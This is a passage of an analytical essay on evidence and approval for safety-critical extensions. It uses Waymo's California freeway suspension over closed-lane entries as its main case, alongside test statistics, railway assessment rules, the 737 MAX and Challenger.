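Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. The DMV's finding that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" is compatible with that claim.

A defect that could kill a road worker may barely change the average crash rate, as an example with invented round numbers shows. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, and the cars have had two, which is 95% fewer. The 24 recorded entries into closed freeway lanes caused no collisions, so they add nothing to the crash count. But if one such entry in 20 causes a serious crash, we would expect 1.2 serious crashes from 24 entries. Even with those added, the company could still claim about 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

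The average also covers every kind of road. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025 and stopped for part of the following year, so most of the miles are probably on city streets. This is the same problem as the few rainy night-time miles in a very large record, except that freeway driving has produced known failures.

A rising crash total doesn't necessarily mean that a fleet's cars have become more dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. A fleet that drives five times as far with a 40% lower crash rate will have three times as many crashes, though more people will also be exposed to its cars.

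Waymo says that the encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and that the recalls are standard steps in improving its technology as it takes on harder driving. It stopped freeway rides beyond California without being ordered to. Waymo could also argue more strongly that, if its cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways overall, sending those passengers back to human drivers may cause more injuries than the closed-lane entries would have. To make that case, it would have to publish a crash rate for freeways alone and include the risk to workers, who don't choose to take part.

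The DMV's case depends on the incidents having recurred. Its spokesman told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the events of 18 May. A single entry might be bad luck, but entries that continue after the company has restricted the service, changed the software and restarted are evidence that it doesn't yet understand the fault. The next car may meet a worker standing in the lane. No one had been hurt, but that is limited reassurance. If one entry in 20 led to a serious crash, there would still be about a 29% chance of seeing none in 24 entries.

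The DMV's restriction fits both Waymo's good record and the known defect. It removed the part of the service with the defect and left the street service, which supplies most of the good record, running at more than half a million trips a week across the country. The condition for lifting the order is vaguer. Waymo has to show that it has taken "effective corrective actions", with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The condition sets no numerical threshold, so Waymo can't know when it has done enough, and the DMV could find it hard to refuse an application that describes plenty of testing.

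### Showing that the fault is gone

A few weeks without failures can be weak evidence that a software change worked. If the old rate was 1 entry in 500 encounters with a closure, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no entries in the next 300 encounters even if the change had no effect.

By the formula for failure-free tests, the operator needs about 15,000 encounters without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 1 in 5,000. If it allows one entry, it needs about 23,700 encounters. Fifty test cars that each met four closures a night would reach 15,000 encounters in 75 nights.

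Waymo had about six weeks between the first software updates on 16 June and the return of public rides in Phoenix on 29 July. Its cars would have had to meet about 350 closures a day to complete 15,000 encounters in that time. That may be possible for such a large fleet, but Waymo has not published how many closures its cars met.

Encounters at the same closure are not independent, just as wet approaches in the same storm are not. If the 15,000 encounters took place at only 150 closures, they may show only that the software fails at fewer than 2% of closures. The operator should therefore also report the number of separate closures, cities and road crews.

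Waymo's earlier fix for school buses suggests that deploying a software update should not be enough to restore an extension. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had moved off while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the company had updated the software in November, but the Austin school district counted at least five more violations afterwards. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

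This history affects how much testing the next correction needs. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident, before any road tests, that a correction has reduced the failure rate to 1 in 50,000 or better. Conservative Bayesian inference requires about 8,700 failure-free encounters to support 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 5,000. If the assessor's prior confidence is only 20%, it requires about 24,100. Waymo had made three rounds of changes by 6 November, and its cars entered more closed lanes after each round. An assessor would need a convincing explanation of the cause before assigning a prior confidence close to 80%.

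### Staged and simulated closures

The operator needs fewer encounters if it tests the closures most likely to cause a failure. Suppose engineers find that every entry happened where the cones were far apart and traffic was cutting in from the next lane, and that 1 in 20 of the closures the cars meet are like this. An overall rate of 1 in 500 then means that the cars entered 1 in 25 of these closures. The overall target of 1 in 5,000 becomes 1 in 250 for these closures, which the operator can demonstrate with 748 failure-free runs at staged closures of this type instead of 15,000 ordinary encounters.

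The saving depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail:

- If difficult closures are actually 1 in 10, the same 748 runs support an overall rate of only 1 in 2,500.
- If the car also enters ordinary closures once in 4,000 encounters, it misses the target even with a perfect score on the difficult ones.
- If the test team sets out the same cones in the same pattern every time, 748 runs are little better than one.

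The team therefore has to vary the spacing, lighting, signs, vehicles and traffic, preferably with some layouts designed by people who had no part in the correction. It also needs a sample of ordinary closures to check that they are easier.

Engineers could also use the recorded entries for testing, by developing the correction on 16 of the 24 and holding back the other eight. If the new software handled all eight correctly, its failure rate on similar closures could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Passing would be weak evidence that the correction works, but a single failure would be enough to reject it.

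Engineers can use simulation to produce thousands of variations on each recorded entry, moving the cones, dimming the lights or adding a truck that hides the first sign. This is a good way to find difficult closures. But simulated cones may be easier to recognise than real ones, so simulated runs are a poor way to reach the 15,000, and engineers still need matched runs at some of the staged closures to check the simulator. Simulation is probably more trustworthy for the second of Waymo's possible faults, where the car has seen the cones but chooses badly.

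Supervised driving on real freeways includes closures that nobody thought to build in the other two. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The company has to reconstruct each takeover, as the airline does when a pilot steps in, and count every probable entry into a closure as a failure.

If the results are good enough, the operator can bring the service back in stages. Suppose it restores a tenth of its freeway driving, about 100 encounters a week, and agrees to stop if even one car enters a closed lane. If the correction did nothing and the rate is still 1 in 500 encounters, this rule has a 55% chance of stopping the service within four weeks and a 95% chance within 15. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, the chance of a needless stop over those 15 weeks is about 26%. If the correction did nothing and the operator restored the full service,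 about 30 cars would enter closed lanes over the 15 weeks, compared with about three for the smaller service if nobody stopped it.

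## Who should accept the evidence?

Suppose Waymo stages 748 lane closures and its cars handle every one. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough to let passengers back onto the freeway. That decision combines four acts, which companies and regulators often treat as one: producing the evidence, checking it, accepting the remaining risk, and authorising use.

In the runway example, the manufacturer might produce a record of 2,995 wet approaches without a dangerous error. An assessor checks the record and may find that the approaches all took place in only 30 storms. If the assessor accepts the record, the airline decides whether it can accept an error rate that could still be close to one in 1,000. The regulator then decides whether the airline may carry passengers at that risk. A refusal from the assessor means the evidence is weak, but the airline may refuse because the risk is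 too high, even if the evidence is good.

A regulator can also give permission before the company accepts that its system is ready. On 21 November 2025 the California DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported that Waymo had not announced a timetable for the new areas and still needed the Public Utilities Commission's approval for San Diego. Waymo's managers still had to decide when the cars were ready for each city.

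### Comparing the candidates

The developer has to produce most of the evidence because it has the data. The table compares four candidates for the other three acts.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Liability | Ability to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety board | Best, including failed tests | Low, since the company profits from the extension | The company pays, seldom the board members | Can stop a release within hours |
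| Operator | Knows the routes, weather and staff, but may not know the component | Partial, since it also wants the service | Answers to passengers and holds the licence | Can decline to use the component |
| Independent assessor | Depends on access and time | High if the developer neither chooses nor pays it | Often limited by contract | Can write an unfavourable report, but usually can't stop use |
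| Regulator | Depends on what companies disclose | High in principle | Rarely pays for a wrong approval | Can refuse by law |

Liability gives people only a limited reason to be careful. A small developer can't pay out more than it owns, and in 1984 the US Supreme Court barred claims that the FAA had been negligent in certifying aircraft. Regulatory staff who approve an extension therefore risk their reputations more than their budgets.

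The regulator's main advantage is that it can refuse when the company would rather continue. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, called the DMV's order of November 2026 firmer action than he had seen before, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He added that airport trips, which usually need freeways, are a large part of what such a service can earn. A safety board inside the company has to give up that income on its own initiative.

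The comparison suggests that an independent assessor should check the evidence, the operator should accept the risk, and the regulator should authorise the use. The operator can stop using the component on any day and has to answer for the result. The developer's board should be able to block a release but shouldn't give the final approval. Waymo both develops and operates its cars, filling two of the four roles, so outside checks matter more.

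### How Waymo approves a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes the company's process for determining readiness, at a time when its cars had driven only 74,000 miles without a driver. Any software upgrade, major hardware change, new operating mode or significant expansion of the ODD needed a readiness determination. Waymo set performance criteria before each launch and predicted whether the cars would meet them. A Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams handled issues that needed senior managers' attention. New driverless operations were to start small and grow as the cars met expectations.

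The current account, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, 2025), lists twelve criteria for approving a release. The questions below are examples for a freeway service.

| Criterion | Question for a freeway service |
|---|---|
| System safety | Have engineers analysed what happens if a car stops in a fast lane? |
| Cybersecurity | Could an attacker interfere with the cars? |
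| Verification and validation | Has the car passed the tests attached to each requirement? |
| Collision avoidance testing | Does the car avoid someone who cuts in as well as a reference driver would? |
| Predicted collision risk | How will crashes per million miles compare with human drivers', at each level of severity? |
| Impeded progress | How often will cars stop or get stranded near fast traffic? |
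| Rules of the road | At what share of closures does the car obey the signs? |
| Vulnerable road users | How does the car behave near people on foot? |
| High severity assessment | Which foreseeable situations could seriously injure someone? |
| Conservative severity estimates | How bad could each known bug plausibly be? |
| Risk management | Has the team dealt with every risk above "very low" on time? |
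| Field safety | Can staff notice a new danger and suspend the service? |

Three tiers of people apply the criteria. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets in advance and later decides on the release.

The board also decides how to release the software. It can leave an uncertain condition, such as denser fog, out of the ODD, install the software on part of the fleet first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in one city than another. The mileage cap addresses increased exposure, a kind of extension that California's amendment list and the FDA's change plans leave out. Separate reviews assess whether support staff are ready for the new service, and Favarò and colleagues give the move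 from streets to freeways as an example.

They combine the twelve results by judgement because they don't think a fully quantitative total is achievable for such a complex system. No criterion takes formal priority, and a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Using judgement is fair, since adding a cybersecurity score to a crash rate would produce a number with no clear meaning. But it also makes it easier for a board that wants to launch to excuse one bad result when the other eleven are good. Closed-lane entries may barely change a crash rate, so a minimum success rate at closures that no other result could offset would protect road workers better.

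At Waymo, the team that writes and challenges the safety case is independent of the people who run the evaluation methods, and a further internal reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for the company. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, which they want industry and regulators to agree on later. Outsiders therefore can't tell what rate of closed-lane entries the board accepted when it approved public freeway rides.

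Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The review lasted several months and compared both programmes with industry standards and best practice. Such an audit can find that a company has a sound method for arguing about safety, but different evidence is needed to find out whether a particular software version recognises a closed lane.

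### Assessment bodies on European railways

European railways must use an assessor whose competence someone outside the company has approved. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies when a railway company wants to make a technical, operational or organisational change. If the change affects safety, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether it is significant, considering how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether the company can monitor and undo it, and what earlier small changes it adds to.

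That last criterion is useful for extensions made in stages. An airline could move its detector from drizzle to light rain and then to moderate rain, and call each step minor. Under the railway criteria, it would have to consider the steps together.

For a significant change, the proposer must appoint an assessment body. The body can be a person or an organisation, inside or outside the company, but must be independent of the design and the risk assessment (European Union Agency for Railways [ERA], 2022). According to ERA's summary of the regulation, the body checks whether the proposer applied the risk process correctly and whether the results are sound, and it must be accredited or officially recognised as competent. *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), confirms that in-house bodies are allowed. It adds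 that the proposer must identify and control the risks of a change even when the change isn't significant.

An in-house railway assessor, like Waymo's safety case team, checks its own employer. Waymo describes the team's leaders as certified safety experts, but the railway rule goes further by requiring outside approval of the assessor.

The railway rule also keeps checking separate from acceptance. The assessment body writes a report, and the proposer decides what to do about it. If the proposer disagrees with part of the report, it must justify the disagreement in writing, which makes it much harder for managers to claim later that nobody warned them. The assessment body can't stop the change, although a separate authority may still have to authorise a new or altered train.

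The weak point is the first step, where the proposer decides whether the change is significant and can avoid the cost of an assessor by deciding that it isn't.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company presents an extension as a small change. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward and higher than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

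Boeing first designed MCAS for a steep, high-speed turn that airliners hardly ever make in service. It activated only when both the load on the aircraft and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help near a stall at low speed. The load stays close to normal there, so Boeing removed the load requirement. Control surfaces also have less effect at low speed, so Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now move the stabiliser about four times as far, in conditions closer to ordinary flight, and a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger it.

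According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the programme's general manager and its chief project engineer approved the redesign of MCAS in March 2016. The committee found that the chief project engineer did not fully understand MCAS when he approved it. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, arguing that the system operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

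In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two new aircraft made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

Some of the missing information was known to authorised representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA lets check compliance on its behalf. Four of them knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. US guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA about the test. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one raised concerns about repeated activation, but the FAA didn't hear about them.

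In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. They warned in their notes that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed.

Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, naming it and describing it as new. Other inquiries suggest that the FAA could have been told this and still not have understood the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from several countries' aviation authorities, found that Boeing's certification documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of the system's inputs and limits of authority, and that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would activate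 only in limited conditions. These findings matter because Democratic staff wrote the House report, which readers might otherwise suspect of partisanship. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system's extension to low speed. Only one of them stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

An approval could guard against this by stating the limits it depends on. If the FAA's approval of the manual had listed the speed range, the 0.6 degrees and the two measurements, each part of the redesign would have suspended the approval until someone reviewed it again. An airline's approval for its runway detector could likewise list the software version, the heaviest permitted rain and the pilot's role.

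### Challenger and the burden of proof

Evidence about an extension is often too thin to settle the matter. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a well-known example.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights. The coldest of those flights had launched at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder. A 1989 article, reprinted in part by the University of Waterloo, describes a three-hour teleconference the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA officials challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential inquiry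 that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

The engineers' case looked weak partly because the discussion centred on the seven flights with damage. Those flights took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The pattern becomes clear when the 16 flights without damage are included.

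| Temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, the statisticians who wrote the 1989 article, used all 23 flights to predict what would happen at 31°F (−1°C). They fitted a logistic curve, which relates the probability p of damage to the temperature t:

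ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × t

Fitting this curve to the six main joint seals on each flight gives a ≈ 5.09 and b ≈ −0.116. The estimated chance of damage to any one seal is 14% at 60°F and 82% at 31°F. The 82% estimate requires extending the curve 22 degrees below the lowest temperature in the data, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 99%.

Damage doesn't always destroy a rocket, so Dalal and colleagues also estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at at least 13% at 31°F, and at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimate, the distribution at 31°F had a mean of at least 16% and a median of at least 13%. They did this work after the accident, when they knew which variable to examine, and a statistician on the call might not have chosen the same model overnight. But the count of cold and warm flights needed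 no model, and it would have been enough to justify a delay.

If the estimated chance of disaster is 13%, whether the shuttle flies depends on who has the burden of proof. It flies if engineers must show that a disaster is more likely than not, and waits if managers must show that the chance is below 1%, because neither group can meet its standard. Suppose the runway detector has made 20 approaches in heavy rain without an error. We can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below 14%. That isn't enough for a critic to show that the detector is dangerous or for the airline to show that it is safe, so the burden of proof again decides whether the airline can use it.

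The people who want the extension should have to show that its risk is below a stated limit. Requiring them to prove that there is no risk would keep anything new from flying, because nobody can prove a system completely safe. If they lack evidence for a large extension, they can start with a smaller one. Waiting can lead to deaths when the alternative is more dangerous, but a company that relies on this argument should have to supply evidence for it too.

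Putting the burden on managers works only if they have to state the risk as a number. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that before the accident, NASA assessed the safety of the whole shuttle qualitatively, although analysts had studied some subsystems quantitatively. Managers put the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000, and later analysis put it at about 1 in 100. Boisjoly argued after the accident, in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, that neither organisation had adequately re-examined how it assessed risk.

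California's freeway order puts the burden of proof on Waymo, as Kelety (2026) describes in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company can't end the restrictions by pointing out that nobody has been hurt.

### Should regulators delegate?

Delegation lets the people who know a design best check it. A regulator can't employ a specialist in every aircraft system or every kind of neural network, and an employee of the manufacturer sees design changes months before an official does. Even the 737 MAX offers some support for delegation, since a Boeing representative asked the right question about the sensor nearly three years before the first crash.

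The failure came after the checking, when four representatives didn't tell the FAA about the simulator test. Their decisions weren't independent, because they had the same employer. If they had been independent, and each representative had had a 50% chance of telling the FAA, the chance that all four would stay silent would have been 1 in 16. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

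The regulator would not necessarily solve the problem by taking back all the work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed. A better reform would let delegates keep checking routine work but require them to report concerns directly to the regulator, which would decide on every extension itself. A US law of December 2020 partly does this by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and limiting what the FAA can delegate before it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

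Outside experts don't work for the developer, but the developer may still choose and pay them. Suppose each of five assessors independently has a 20% chance of passing a weak safety case. A developer that can ask them one after another has a 67% chance of finding one who will pass it. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the assessor or by requiring the developer to disclose every assessor it has approached. Outsiders also know less about the system than its developers, so their contract has to give them access to the failed tests and raw data as well as the finished argument. California's DMV can consult outside experts, and the new UN rules for automated driving include an audit, but neither helps much if the assessors see only a summary.

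Recognising another country's approval saves time and lets a small country benefit from a larger one's specialists, but one authority's mistake can spread to every country that relies on it. China, the European Union and Canada had relied to varying degrees on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX, but had kept the power to reject it. After the aircraft's second crash, in March 2019, they grounded it before the FAA did. European regulators then did their own review and cleared the aircraft about two months after the FAA.

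An authority could accept another country's checks of a learned component and still decide for itself how much risk its own people should bear. For example, Britain could accept a German laboratory's measurements of a traffic-sign detector, then require new evidence for British signs and weather. The developer would not have to repeat the laboratory tests.

### Who speaks for the people at risk?

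Unlike a passenger, who can refuse to get into a driverless car, a road worker behind a row of cones can't refuse to have one drive past and has no contract with the company. None of the four candidates automatically represents that worker.

Local politicians sometimes try to influence the decision to accept the evidence. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that, before the launch, state senator Dave Cortese objected that Waymo was taking a tremendous risk with as little local control as possible. Cities in California can't regulate robotaxis. Local officials also disagree about them, and the mayor of San Jose had urged the state to allow the service. The article also reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent about safety. That may be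 true, but a company that profits from the service is poorly placed to consent on society's behalf.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, standards and regulation, argues that some risk will always remain and that regulation has to define an acceptable level. It also argues that society should help define that level, partly so that people understand that the risk will not fall to zero.

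The level of acceptable risk depends on values as well as statistics, so statistical expertise alone can't settle it. One objection to public hearings is that they reward the loudest voices and could block a service that would save lives. Another is that few people can judge a statistical argument. Both are reasons to leave the checking of the evidence to specialists. The public has no single view, so a regulator would have to hear separately from passengers, who gain from a freeway service, and from workers, who may bear its risks without benefiting.

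People exposed to the risk also know about hazards that developers can miss. Road crews know how often closures have missing signs or knocked-over cones, and highway patrol officers know how a traffic break looks from behind. A regulator could ask both groups to review the hazard list and design some of the staged closures before a freeway service begins. It could also give the crews a direct way to report cars that enter a closure, so that the count doesn't depend on the cars detecting their own errors.
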